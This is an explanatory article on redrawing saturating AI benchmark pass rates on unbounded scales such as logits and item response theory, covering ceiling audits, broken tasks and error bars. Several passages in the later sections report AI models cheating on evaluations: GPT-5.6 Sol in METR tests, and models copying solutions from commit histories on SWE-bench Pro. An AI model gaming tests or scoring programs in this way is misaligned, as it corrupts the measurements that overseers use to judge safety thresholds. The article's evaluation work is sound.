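# Converting saturating AI pass rates into unbounded ability scales for forecasting

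## Why pass rates stop showing progress, and what changing the scale does

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare AI models. The usual result is a pass rate, the share of the tasks, or of repeated attempts at them, that a model completes correctly. Pass rates are easy to compute and explain, and while a benchmark is new they separate strong models from weak ones fairly well. Later, the leading models all score near the top, and a chart of the best score over time goes flat even if models are improving as fast as before. To extend such a chart, forecasters often redraw it on a scale with no upper limit. The subject here is how they do that and how far to trust the straighter lines that tend to result.

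Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from history to genetics, rose quickly and then levelled off within about five years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives scores of 43.9 percent for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4 for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7 for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2 for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Scores therefore rose 42.5 points in the first three years and 3.8 in the next two. Part of the slowdown comes from the exam itself, since about 6.5 percent of its questions contain errors and a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent. The rest could be arithmetic, because halving the share of tasks a model fails adds 25 points to a score of 50 percent, 5 points to a score of 90, and half a point to a score of 99.

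Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the leading AI models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) requires that the top scores be statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone could reach. If the top models tie at a low score, the benchmark has stagnated rather than saturated, and a better generation of models may produce distinguishable scores again.

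To measure this, Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get a number R, then compute exp(−R²). The index is 1 when the gap is zero and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or higher. That count is less reliable than it looks. The index uses the best observed score in place of the maximum, so five AI models tied at 30 percent also produce a high value. It also treats a test of n tasks as though it had only √n tasks. If the best AI model scores 93 percent and the fifth-best 90 percent on a test of 400 tasks, the index is 0.89, but using all 400 tasks in the formula would give 0.10. When Akhtar and colleagues used n instead of √n across their sample, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed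 in the same one of five bands. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore more robust than any count of how many have saturated.

Developers often stop publishing scores on a saturated benchmark, so the series ends rather than continuing as a flat line. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the makers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no result on MMLU or on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, though it adds that developers may also leave out scores for strategic reasons. Scores on the replacement tests start low again. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder successor to MMLU, the best AI model scored 13.4 percent when the exam launched in early 2025. A forecaster can't tell from the percentages alone how 13 percent on the new exam relates to 90 percent on the old one.

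### The trouble for safety forecasts

Several AI developers have safety policies based on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for new safeguards. They have used benchmarks to help argue that a model is still below a threshold. That argument fails when the model gets nearly everything right, because a near-perfect score gives a lower bound on its ability but no upper bound.

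This has already happened at Anthropic, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), by a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's tests could show that earlier AI models had not crossed one threshold, but they could not show this for Claude Opus 4.6, which maxed them out. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote colleague. They said no, and in February 2026 Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. The researchers may well be right, but forecasters can't extrapolate a trend from their opinions.

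Adding harder tasks would help, but it is expensive. The same METR researcher estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new tasks, at 32 hours a task, would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. A forecaster wants to know when models will reach the threshold, but if it lies beyond the hardest task in the test, it can't be plotted on a pass-rate axis, which ends at 100%.

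### The logit

The simplest way to remove the upper limit starts from the odds of success, the pass rate p divided by the failure rate 1 − p. The natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), is the logit. It is zero at a pass rate of 50 percent, negative below that and positive above, and it runs to infinity in both directions. Here is an invented series for the best AI model in each of four years:

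| Year | Pass rate | Odds of success | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 73% | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 88% | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 95% | 19 | 2.9 |

The pass rate gains 23 points, then 15, then 7, while the logit gains about one unit every year. A straight line fitted to the four pass rates predicts an impossible 114 percent for year 5. Fitting the line to the logits instead predicts a logit a little under 4, which converts to a possible pass rate of 98 percent.

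Converting pass rates to logits adds no new measurements, and it magnifies errors near the top of the scale along with real differences. On a test of 100 tasks, one more success raises the logit by 0.04 when the pass rate is 50 percent and by 0.7 when it is 98 percent. At a perfect score, the logit is infinite.

### A ladder of tasks

The usual reason for plotting the logarithm of the odds comes from the statistics of human exams. We can picture each task, which test statisticians call an item, as a rung on a ladder. The rung's height represents the task's difficulty, and each AI model stands beside the ladder at a height that represents its ability. Statisticians can't observe either height directly, so they infer both from the record of which models solved which tasks.

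A perfectly consistent AI model would solve every task below its ability level and none above it. Real models sometimes fail easy tasks and solve hard ones, so their chance of success falls gradually as tasks get harder. A task's difficulty is the ability level at which a model has a 50% chance of solving it, leaving aside lucky guesses. Its discrimination is how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes that level. The statistician assumes the exact shape of this rise by choosing a link function, the curve that converts the gap between ability and difficulty into a probability.

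Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the same idea to whole benchmarks in one line:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the AI model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which serves as the discrimination parameter. The link function σ is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). With α set to 1, an AI model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent, and models one, two and three units above it score 73, 88 and 95 percent, as in the table. With α set to 2, a model only one unit above scores 88 percent. The logit is the inverse of the logistic curve, so taking the logit of the score gives α(C − D). If the logistic curve is the right one, the logit of a pass rate is therefore ability in different units, and it rises in a straight line over time when ability grows at a steady rate.

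The ladder also explains why a pass rate flattens. Once an AI model is well above the top rung, further gains in ability add almost nothing to the number of tasks it solves. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, notes that near both 0 and 100 percent, a wide range of abilities corresponds to similar scores. Its data on three mathematics tests show how narrow a range of ability each one covers. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92 percent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 1 percent on a mock version of the AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. GPT-5, at its medium setting, scored 87 percent on the mock AIME and 25 percent on the harder FrontierMath. GSM8K alone could have shown at most eight percentage points of improvement between these two models.

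The shape of the pass-rate curve depends on how the tasks are spread across difficulty levels as well as on how AI models improve. The pass rate rises quickly as models pass a difficulty level with many tasks, and slowly where there are few. Test designers seldom plan this spread with forecasting in mind.

### Order and distance

Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale. They show who beat whom but not by how much, so first and second place could be one second or one hour apart. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which equal differences mean equal amounts, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the zero and the size of the unit, but a straight line on a temperature chart stays straight.

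Most changes of scale, though, can turn a straight line into a curve or a curve into a straight line, even when they preserve order and so leave the ranking of AI models unchanged. In the table, the yearly gain in pass rate shrank by about two thirds between the first year and the last. Over the same period, the yearly gain in logits held steady, and the yearly gain in odds of success grew nearly sevenfold. All three measures describe the same four AI models in the same order, with the same tasks solved, and a chart of any of them would be accurate.

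Claims that AI progress is slowing, steady or accelerating compare distances between scores, so they need an interval scale. Test scores alone support little more than a ranking. The distances on a logit chart come from the logistic link function, which is a modelling choice. Epoch AI describes its own index as linear, so that in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that no existing scale of AI ability justifies that interpretation.

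The dispute matters in practice because at least one safety threshold now depends on the speed of progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets a threshold with two conditions. Overall capability progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and the speed-up must be plausibly due to AI doing that research. Cotra judges that Anthropic has probably crossed this threshold already. "Twice as fast" is meaningful on an interval scale, whatever its zero and units, but not on an ordinal scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds acceleration in three of four measures, and one of the three is the logarithm of a quantity that many people plot without the logarithm. A steady trend in the logarithm would be exponential growth in the original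 units.

A straight trend line is weak evidence on its own, because a forecaster who tries enough scales will find one that makes almost any steadily rising series look straight. The line deserves more trust if there was a reason to choose the scale before anyone saw the trend, or if the line predicts scores that weren't used to fit it.

### Four scales, and the order of work

Forecasters mostly use four transformations. The logit needs only the pass rate on a single test. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, jointly estimates the ability of every AI model and the difficulty of every item from the full table of successes and failures. A capability index fits one ability scale to the scores from many benchmarks, so AI models that never took the same test can still appear on the same chart. Ho and colleagues fitted theirs to 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks.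 The 50% time horizon measures ability in hours instead of abstract units. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, that an AI model is expected to complete half the time.

Even a scale with no upper limit becomes imprecise when the test has too few hard tasks. Lee reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks and too few harder ones remained to measure its ability precisely. Saturation, which flattens the line on a pass-rate chart, here makes the error bar too wide to show the trend.

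The forecaster first audits the test for broken tasks and errors in the answer key, to establish what a perfect solver could score. The audit has to come before any transformation, because transforming scores near the top turns small errors into large ones. The forecaster then chooses a scale that suits the data. A single published percentage allows little more than a logit, while item-by-item results allow many more options. The next step is to check the scale's assumptions, especially the link function and whether tasks that are hard for people are also hard for AI. Only after these checks is it worth fitting a trend, preferably more than one, and testing each against scores held back from the fit. Finally, the forecaster converts the trend into terms that a safety policy can use, such as a pass rate on particular tasks or a range of dates for crossing a threshold. The converted forecast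 has to include the uncertainty from every earlier step.

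## Finding the real ceiling: wrong answer keys and broken tasks

Some benchmark tasks are impossible to pass. The answer key may be wrong, or the scoring program may check for something that isn't in the instructions. These faults matter little while AI models are weak. Suppose 30 tasks in a test of 1,000 are broken. A model with a pass rate of 60 percent fails 400 tasks, so the broken ones make up 7.5 percent of its failures. At a pass rate of 95 percent, they make up 30 of its 50 failures, and at 96 percent, 30 of 40. Near the top, most failures come from faults in the test, and converting the pass rate to a logit magnifies the effect of those faults.

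### A curve that levels off below 100 percent

The logistic curve rises from 0 to 1. Test statisticians also use a version with four parameters, which can start above 0 and level off below 1:

P = c + (d − c)·σ(a(θ − b))

Here P is the chance that an AI model passes an item, θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. The guessing floor c is a very weak model's chance of success, such as 0.25 on a four-option question. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) defines the ceiling d as the probability that an arbitrarily strong model matches the answer key. This is close to 1 for a sound item and can be close to 0 for an item with a wrong key.

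A forecaster who has only the overall score can treat the whole test as one large item, whose ceiling d is the average of the items' ceilings. If 3 percent of the items are unsolvable and the rest are sound, d is 0.97. Solving the equation for a(θ − b) gives ln((P − c)/(d − P)), where P is the pass rate. When c is zero, this is the logit of P/d.

Suppose the best AI model improves from 95 to 96 percent on this test. The ordinary logit goes from 2.94 to 3.18, a step of 0.23. Dividing by 0.97 first gives 97.9 and 99.0 percent, whose logits are 3.86 and 4.56, a step of 0.70. The step triples because the AI model has halved its genuine failures, from 20 tasks in 1,000 to 10, while its total failures fell only from 50 to 40. The size of the step depends heavily on the ceiling:

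| Assumed ceiling | Logit at 95% | Logit at 96% | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.94 | 3.18 | 0.23 |
| 98% | 3.46 | 3.87 | 0.42 |
| 97% | 3.86 | 4.56 | 0.70 |
| 96.5% | 4.15 | 5.26 | 1.11 |
| 96% | 4.55 | infinite | infinite |

Lowering the ceiling hardly changes the logits of lower scores. At a pass rate of 50 percent, a ceiling of 97 percent instead of 100 raises the logit only from 0 to 0.06. Because the effect is larger at high scores, a mistaken ceiling bends a trend line as well as shifting it.

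### What auditors have found

The best-known audit is MMLU-Redux, a 2024 relabelling of MMLU that produced the 6.5 percent error rate mentioned earlier. Land and Bikel note that the errors were large enough to change the ranking of AI models. In 2025 another group proposed "platinum benchmarks", which curators clean to minimize wrong labels. Both projects dealt mainly with questions and answer keys. Tests of AI agents can break in more places, because the agent works inside a software environment and a program usually scores the result. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) cites an audit of ten agent benchmarks that found flawed outcome checks in seven.

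Several larger audits appeared in 2026. OpenAI examined two versions of SWE-bench, a family of coding tests built from real changes to software projects, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Epoch AI corrected its FrontierMath problems and described the result in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Wang, Bianchi and colleagues used an AI model to inspect tasks from 168 benchmarks in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026).

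| Tasks | Sample and method | Share with flaws |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 coding tasks | OpenAI: at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its AI model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs | 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-bench Pro, 731 public coding tasks | OpenAI: an automated filter picked 286 tasks; AI agents with a researcher reviewed them, and separately five engineers per task | 27.4% of all tasks (agents), 34.1% (engineers) |
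| FrontierMath, 350 mathematics problems | Epoch AI: AI-assisted review, then human review | 42% |
| 34,285 tasks of many kinds | Wang and colleagues: Claude Opus 4.7 read the task files and scoring rules | 25.7% overall; 13.2% in mathematics, 14.1% in coding, 20.6% in agent tasks, 25.7% in science |
| 20,986 multiple-choice items | Land and Bikel: a statistical screen of answers from 114 AI models | About 5% flagged, of which 81% were wrong or ambiguous |

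None of these percentages can be subtracted from 100 to get a ceiling. OpenAI's engineers looked only at SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 often failed, so the rate of 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the other 362. That rate amounts to about 82 bad tasks, or 16.4 percent of the test, which would put the ceiling at about 83.6 percent if no model could pass any of them. The best published score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. That gain is 0.35 in ordinary logits but 1.25 with the lower ceiling, so an apparent slowdown could have been rapid progress towards that ceiling.

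OpenAI had a second reason for dropping the test, which also casts doubt on the corrected figure. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's staff considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points on the 500-task test, about as much as the whole six-month gain. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the problem statement didn't explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. Every leading AI model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or specific wording from the problem statement, for at least some tasks. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test during training, and it stopped reporting them.

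An automated audit reports some false flaws and misses some real ones. People checked 56 of the major flaws that Wang and colleagues reported, and confirmed 73 percent outright and 91 percent at least in part. On Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, the auditor caught 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers had independently decided to fix. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2 and by 9.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Some of that rise could be circular, because an auditor that sees AI models failed a task may be more likely to call it broken. Wang and colleagues tested for this and concluded that failures weren't driving the extra findings.

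A developer can greatly underestimate the error rate of its own benchmark. Epoch AI originally put FrontierMath's error rate at 7 percent and later used 10 percent as a conservative figure. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. A forecaster who used the 10 percent figure would have set the ceiling at 90 percent when it may have been closer to 70.

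### Scores above the ceiling

On SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, the best pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If the broken tasks were all impossible, the ceiling would be 72.6 percent by the agents' count and 65.9 percent by the engineers'. The best score is above both, so d − P is negative and has no logarithm. That score means about 587 tasks passed, but only 531 were sound even by the agents' lower count of broken tasks, so the best AI model must have passed at least 56 tasks that the auditors called broken.

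This is partly because some faults make a task easier. Tests with low coverage let an incomplete fix pass. OpenAI's agents found this to be the main fault in 4.1 percent of all tasks, and its engineers put the figure at 9.4 percent. Even without counting those tasks as faulty, the ceiling is only about 76 percent. Cheating may account for some of the rest. The Decoder reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some AI models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. OpenAI also withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

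A slightly fuller equation covers these cases. Let f be the share of broken tasks, p the pass rate on sound tasks and q the pass rate on broken ones:

P = (1 − f)·p + f·q

Dividing the score by 1 − f, where f is the share of tasks that are broken, assumes that q, the AI model's pass rate on those tasks, is zero. If 3 percent of tasks are broken and the score is 96 percent, this gives a pass rate of 99.0 percent on the sound tasks, a logit of 4.56. If the model instead passed every broken task, its pass rate on the sound ones would be only 95.9 percent, a logit of 3.15. A forecaster who has results for each task can avoid this assumption by deleting the broken tasks and recomputing the score.

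AI models can also differ in q. Land and Bikel compared reward models, which are AI models that grade other models' answers, on items whose keys their screen had flagged as wrong. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B matched 78 percent of these keys, compared with 38 percent for its peers. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. Either way, dividing every score by the same ceiling would still give it credit for matching wrong keys.

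An AI model that exploits the scoring program can distort the results of a test even when the answer key is correct. In June 2026, METR detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public AI model it had tested with the same setup. R&D World reports that METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, gave a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

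The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. At METR's estimated long-run rate of one doubling every six to seven months, that is more than two years of progress. Each of the three rules for scoring cheating can bias the estimate. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the AI model couldn't have done the task honestly, and counting it as success credits the model with an ability it didn't demonstrate. Dropping the attempts loses data from some of the most informative tasks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. A forecaster using such a result should fit the trend under each rule and publish all the results.

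### Estimating the ceiling and refitting the trend

The audit starts with the tasks that every strong AI model fails. In the workflow that *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) proposes for Terminal-Bench, an AI auditor labels the defect, gives its evidence and suggests a repair. A second agent then runs the reference solution and challenges the label. Running the reference solution takes little effort and is often enough to decide whether the task is broken, because a task is broken if its own solution fails, for instance by running out of memory.

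A task can be sound even if every model fails it. Land and Bikel's screen flagged six of the 165 questions they used from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science exam whose questions experts wrote and validated. On these six, weaker AI models seemed to guess almost at random, while stronger ones settled on the same plausible wrong answer. A wrong answer key produces the same pattern, so someone who knows the subject has to check whether the key is right.

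Checking only failed tasks also misses tasks that accept wrong answers, so the auditors should check a random sample of passed tasks too. An earlier study that Wang and colleagues cite found that 5.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks had tests too weak to catch wrong solutions.

Next, the forecaster turns the audit into an interval for the ceiling, d. Auditors of Humanity's Last Exam sorted its questions into verified, revised and uncertain, according to *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026). *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an automated auditor, BenchGuard, that grades each suspected fault as confirmed, likely or possible. With labels like these, the forecaster can get the upper limit by counting every doubtful task as sound, and the lower limit by counting every one as broken.

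Auditing a random sample adds sampling error, which can be large. If auditors find six broken tasks in a sample of 200, the estimated share of broken tasks is 3 percent, but the 95% interval runs from about 1.4 to 6.4 percent. The ceiling could therefore be anywhere from 93.6 to 98.6 percent. The step from 95 to 96 percent is worth 0.34 logits if the ceiling is 98.6 percent, but it is undefined if the ceiling is 93.6 percent, because both scores are then above it. For a test this close to saturation, auditing every task that the leading AI models fail is a better use of reviewers' time than auditing a small random sample.

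The forecaster then refits the trend with d set to 1, to the audited estimate and to each of its limits, and then with d free. In the invented four-year series from the last section, the logit rose by about one unit every year. If 3 tasks in 100 are broken, the ceiling is 97 percent and the yearly gains become 1.05, 1.17 and 1.58, so steady progress becomes acceleration. The slope of the fitted line rises from 0.98 to 1.26 a year. The forecaster should report the slope and the projected threshold date for each ceiling, so that readers can see how much the forecast depends on the audit.

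A ceiling below 1 can also account for careless slips, which, unlike broken tasks, are the AI model's own failures. In March 2026 METR refitted its time horizons with success probabilities capped at 99.5 percent, because AI models occasionally fail very easy tasks. Without a cap, the logistic curve has to flatten to fit those failures, which can raise the 50% time horizon. When METR's analyst changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its record. METR's figures imply that the cap lowered the estimate less, to about 11 hours.

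The audit needs repeating as AI models improve. A contributor to METR's task suite found that the easy version of their task had a longer estimated human time than the hard version (18 hours against 10). *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that removing all the tasks with estimated times barely changed the original trend. This is likely because most of them were so hard that no AI model had solved them. Errors in such tasks start to matter once AI models can pass some of them.

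### Why the fit can't supply the ceiling

It is tempting to skip the audit and let the fitting software choose d. Near the top of the curve, and ignoring guessing, the failure rate is approximately

1 − P ≈ (1 − d) + d·e^(−a(θ − b))

The first term is the share of tasks that nobody can pass, and the second is the share that the AI model can't yet pass. A score gives only their sum. Suppose the best AI model scores 93, 95 and 96 percent in three consecutive years. If the ceiling is 100 percent, its logit rises by 0.36 and then 0.23, so progress is slowing. If the ceiling is 97 percent, its logit rises by 0.71 and then 0.70, so progress is steady. Either pattern, continued for another year, would produce a score of about 96.5 percent, so the fourth score wouldn't show which ceiling is right either.

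Results for individual tasks help identify broken ones, because a broken task defeats every AI model while other failures are more scattered. But estimates of a task's ceiling, d, are unstable when d is left free. Land and Bikel describe a mislabelled item to which the software gave a ceiling of 0.73, which doesn't look especially suspicious. Refitting from a different starting point produced a curve that fell as ability rose. They got better results by fitting each item twice, with d fixed at 1 and then at 0, and comparing how well the two curves explained the answers. If the curve with d at 0 fits better, stronger AI models are less likely to match the answer key, so the key is suspect.

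That comparison needs many AI models across a wide range of ability. With all 114 models, 98 percent of the 100 most suspicious items were mislabelled, judged against labels from GPT-5.4. The figure was 90 percent with 29 models and 71 percent with seven. A forecaster studying the frontier may have only a handful of models near the top, and may also have few tasks. In January 2026 METR said its suite had too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters. It also warned that if faulty tasks capped scores at 98 percent, its method would estimate a 99% time horizon of zero for every model. With so little data, it is safer to fix d at the audited value, then vary it across the audited interval, than to estimate it from the scores.

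## Taking the logit of a pass rate, and what it assumes about task difficulty

A forecaster who has settled the ceiling but has only an overall pass rate can still take its logit. The argument for the logit in the first section treated a whole test as one item with one difficulty. Real tests mix easy tasks with hard ones, and the pass rate is an average over all of them:

P(θ) = (1/n) · Σ σ(a(θ − bᵢ))

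As before, θ is the AI model's ability. The n tasks differ in difficulty, bᵢ, but for simplicity share one discrimination, a.

Each term in the sum is a logistic curve. An average of logistic curves centred at different difficulties is generally not logistic, so its logit is generally not a straight line in ability.

In the extreme case, an AI model solves every task whose difficulty is below its ability θ and none above it. The pass rate is then the share of tasks with difficulty below θ, or the cumulative distribution of difficulty at θ. The shape of a chart of pass rate against ability would depend only on how the test's designers had spread the difficulties. Taking the logit would turn the curve into a straight line only if the difficulties followed a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution.

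Most tests fall between the one-difficulty case and the all-or-nothing case. Rodríguez, in *Other Choices of Link*, describes success as a hidden quantity crossing a threshold. Here, the AI model has a random amount of luck on each task and passes when its ability plus luck exceeds the task's difficulty. If the luck follows a logistic distribution with a standard deviation of about 1.8/a, this reproduces the equation above. When a is 1 and difficulties vary by only half a unit, luck varies much more than difficulty, and the logit is nearly a straight line in ability. If difficulties vary by five units, their distribution largely determines the shape of the curve.

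### Other curves that fit about as well

If task difficulties are normally distributed, the appropriate transform is the probit, the inverse of the cumulative normal curve. The complementary log-log, ln(−ln(1 − P)), suits a test with a long tail of easy tasks and very few hard ones. Its mirror image, the log-log, −ln(−ln P), suits a test with a long tail of hard tasks. Like the logit, all three scales run from minus to plus infinity.

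The table applies them to the invented series from the first section, with pass rates of 50, 73, 88 and 95 percent in years 1 to 4. The last column comes from extending a straight line through the scores for years 1 and 3.

| Scale | Difficulties it straightens, if success is all-or-nothing | Gains in successive years | Years from 50% to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log | Long tail of easy tasks | 0.64, 0.48, 0.35 | 4.1 |
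| Probit | Normal | 0.61, 0.56, 0.47 | 5.3 |
| Logit | Logistic | 0.99, 1.00, 0.95 | 6.9 |
| Log-log | Long tail of hard tasks | 0.79, 0.90, 0.91 | 7.7 |

Progress is slowing on the first two scales, roughly steady on the logit and speeding up slightly on the log-log. The predicted dates for reaching 99.9 percent differ by more than three years. The scores are weak evidence for which scale is right. For year 4, the four lines predict 97.5, 96.1, 95.2 and 94.7 percent, and a score of 95 percent on 100 tasks has a standard error of about two points. Rodríguez notes that the logit and probit are almost linear functions of each other between 10 and 90 percent, and that distinguishing the complementary log-log from either would take extremely large samples. A good fit in the middle of the range is therefore little reason to trust one curve's predictions near the top.

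Researchers have used more than one of these curves for AI. Owen (2024) fitted logistic curves to scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench, another broad language test, as a function of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites this as evidence that benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

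*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani et al., 2025) uses a different S-shaped curve. For language models with up to 17 billion parameters, it fits accuracy Q on 12 benchmarks to compute C with the equation −ln Q = A/C^α. Taking logarithms again gives ln(−ln Q) = ln A − α·ln C, so ln(−ln Q) is a straight line in log compute. Before fitting, the paper rescales multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero.

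Krajewski and colleagues chose the equation because it fit their data, and they warn that the overall trend depends heavily on which examples a benchmark contains. Their results and Owen's disagree less near saturation than they might seem to, because the logit and the log-log are both about 4.60 at 99 percent. At 5 percent they are −2.94 and −1.10, so the choice between them matters most when a forecaster uses low or middling scores to set the slope.

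### Two clusters of tasks

None of the four scales works when the difficulties form separate clusters. Suppose half the tasks have difficulty −3 and half have +3, with a equal to 1, perhaps because the designer combined an old, easy test with a new, hard one.

| Ability | Pass rate | Logit | Gain in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0 | |
| 1 | 55.1% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 63.1% | 0.54 | 0.33 |
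| 3 | 74.9% | 1.09 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 86.5% | 1.86 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 94.0% | 2.76 | 0.90 |

At ability 0, the AI model solves 95 percent of the easy tasks and 5 percent of the hard ones. Raising its ability to 1 leaves it well short of the hard tasks' difficulty, and the logit rises by just 0.20. Raising it from 3 to 4 takes it past that difficulty, and the logit rises by 0.77. If ability grew by one unit a year, a forecaster watching the logit would report that progress was nearly four times as fast in the fourth year as in the first, but all of that acceleration would come from the gap in difficulty between the test's easy and hard tasks.

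Scoring each group of tasks separately would remove the problem. The logit of the pass rate on the hard half alone is exactly θ − 3, which rises by one unit for each unit of ability. When a benchmark's publisher reports scores by difficulty tier, plotting each tier separately is therefore safer than plotting the total.

The logit also becomes nearly linear in ability once ability is far above the hardest task. The failure rate there is approximately e^(−aθ) times a constant that depends on the task difficulties, so the logit has a slope of about a, however the difficulties are distributed. This linearity is of limited use because broken tasks and sampling error distort the logit most at that level.

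An average failure rate can follow a different curve from the failure rates on individual problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows this for Pythia language models on 128 mathematics problems, counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeded. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with k. The average failure rate over the problems fell much more slowly, as a power of k.

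The reason is a small group of problems with very low success rates, which make up more and more of the remaining failures. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts would be 1/(k + 1), or about 9 percent after ten attempts. A single problem with a success rate of one half would by then have a failure rate of 0.1 percent. Schaeffer and colleagues also predicted the average curve from the distribution of success rates. On simulated data, this method estimated the exponent with roughly a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the averages. Their horizontal axis is the number of attempts rather than ability, but forecasters can apply the same lesson, because results for individual tasks contain information about the future curve that the total score does not.

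### Sampling error on the logit scale

A pass rate from n independent tasks has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). To convert this to logits, the forecaster divides by the rate at which the pass rate changes per logit. Rodríguez, in *Logit Models for Binary Data*, shows that this rate is p(1 − p), so the standard error of the logit is

1/√(n·p·(1 − p))

With 100 tasks, the standard error of the logit is 0.20 at a pass rate of 50 percent, 0.46 at 95 percent and 1.0 at 99 percent. *Arcsine‐based transformations for meta‐analysis of proportions* (Lin and Xu, 2020) gives the variance, which is the square of the standard error, as one divided by the number of successes plus one divided by the number of failures. When the pass rate is near 100 percent, the second term is much larger, so precision depends mainly on how many tasks the AI model fails. At a pass rate of 99 percent, reducing the standard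 error to 0.1 would take about 10,000 tasks.

In the invented series, the logit rose by 0.95 between years 3 and 4. If each score came from a separate sample of 100 tasks, the standard error of that gain would be 0.55, and the 95% interval would run from about −0.1 to 2.0. The data would be consistent with no progress or with progress at twice the usual rate.

Even these intervals can mislead on a small test. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that standard error bars are usually much too small on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks. The logit version also extends equally far above and below the estimate, although results with very few failures limit how weak the AI model could be much more tightly than how strong it could be. For 99 passes in 100, the formula gives a 95% interval from 2.6 to 6.6 logits, while an exact calculation from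 the binomial distribution gives 2.9 to 8.3.

The right error bar also depends on what is being estimated. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of questions they represent. The formula above applies to the wider population. For the benchmark's own questions, the only sampling error comes from variation in an AI model's answers to the same question, and it disappears if the model always answers the same way. Comparing two AI models on the same tasks also cancels some of the error from the choice of tasks. A forecaster concerned with a real capability usually wants to know accuracy on the wider population, and so needs the larger error bar.

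### What to do with a perfect score

The logit of 100 percent is infinite, and dropping the AI model from the trend would throw away the best result. The usual repair is to add half a success and half a failure. Rodríguez, in *Estimation and Hypothesis Testing*, gives the formula for y successes in n tasks:

ln((y + ½)/(n − y + ½))

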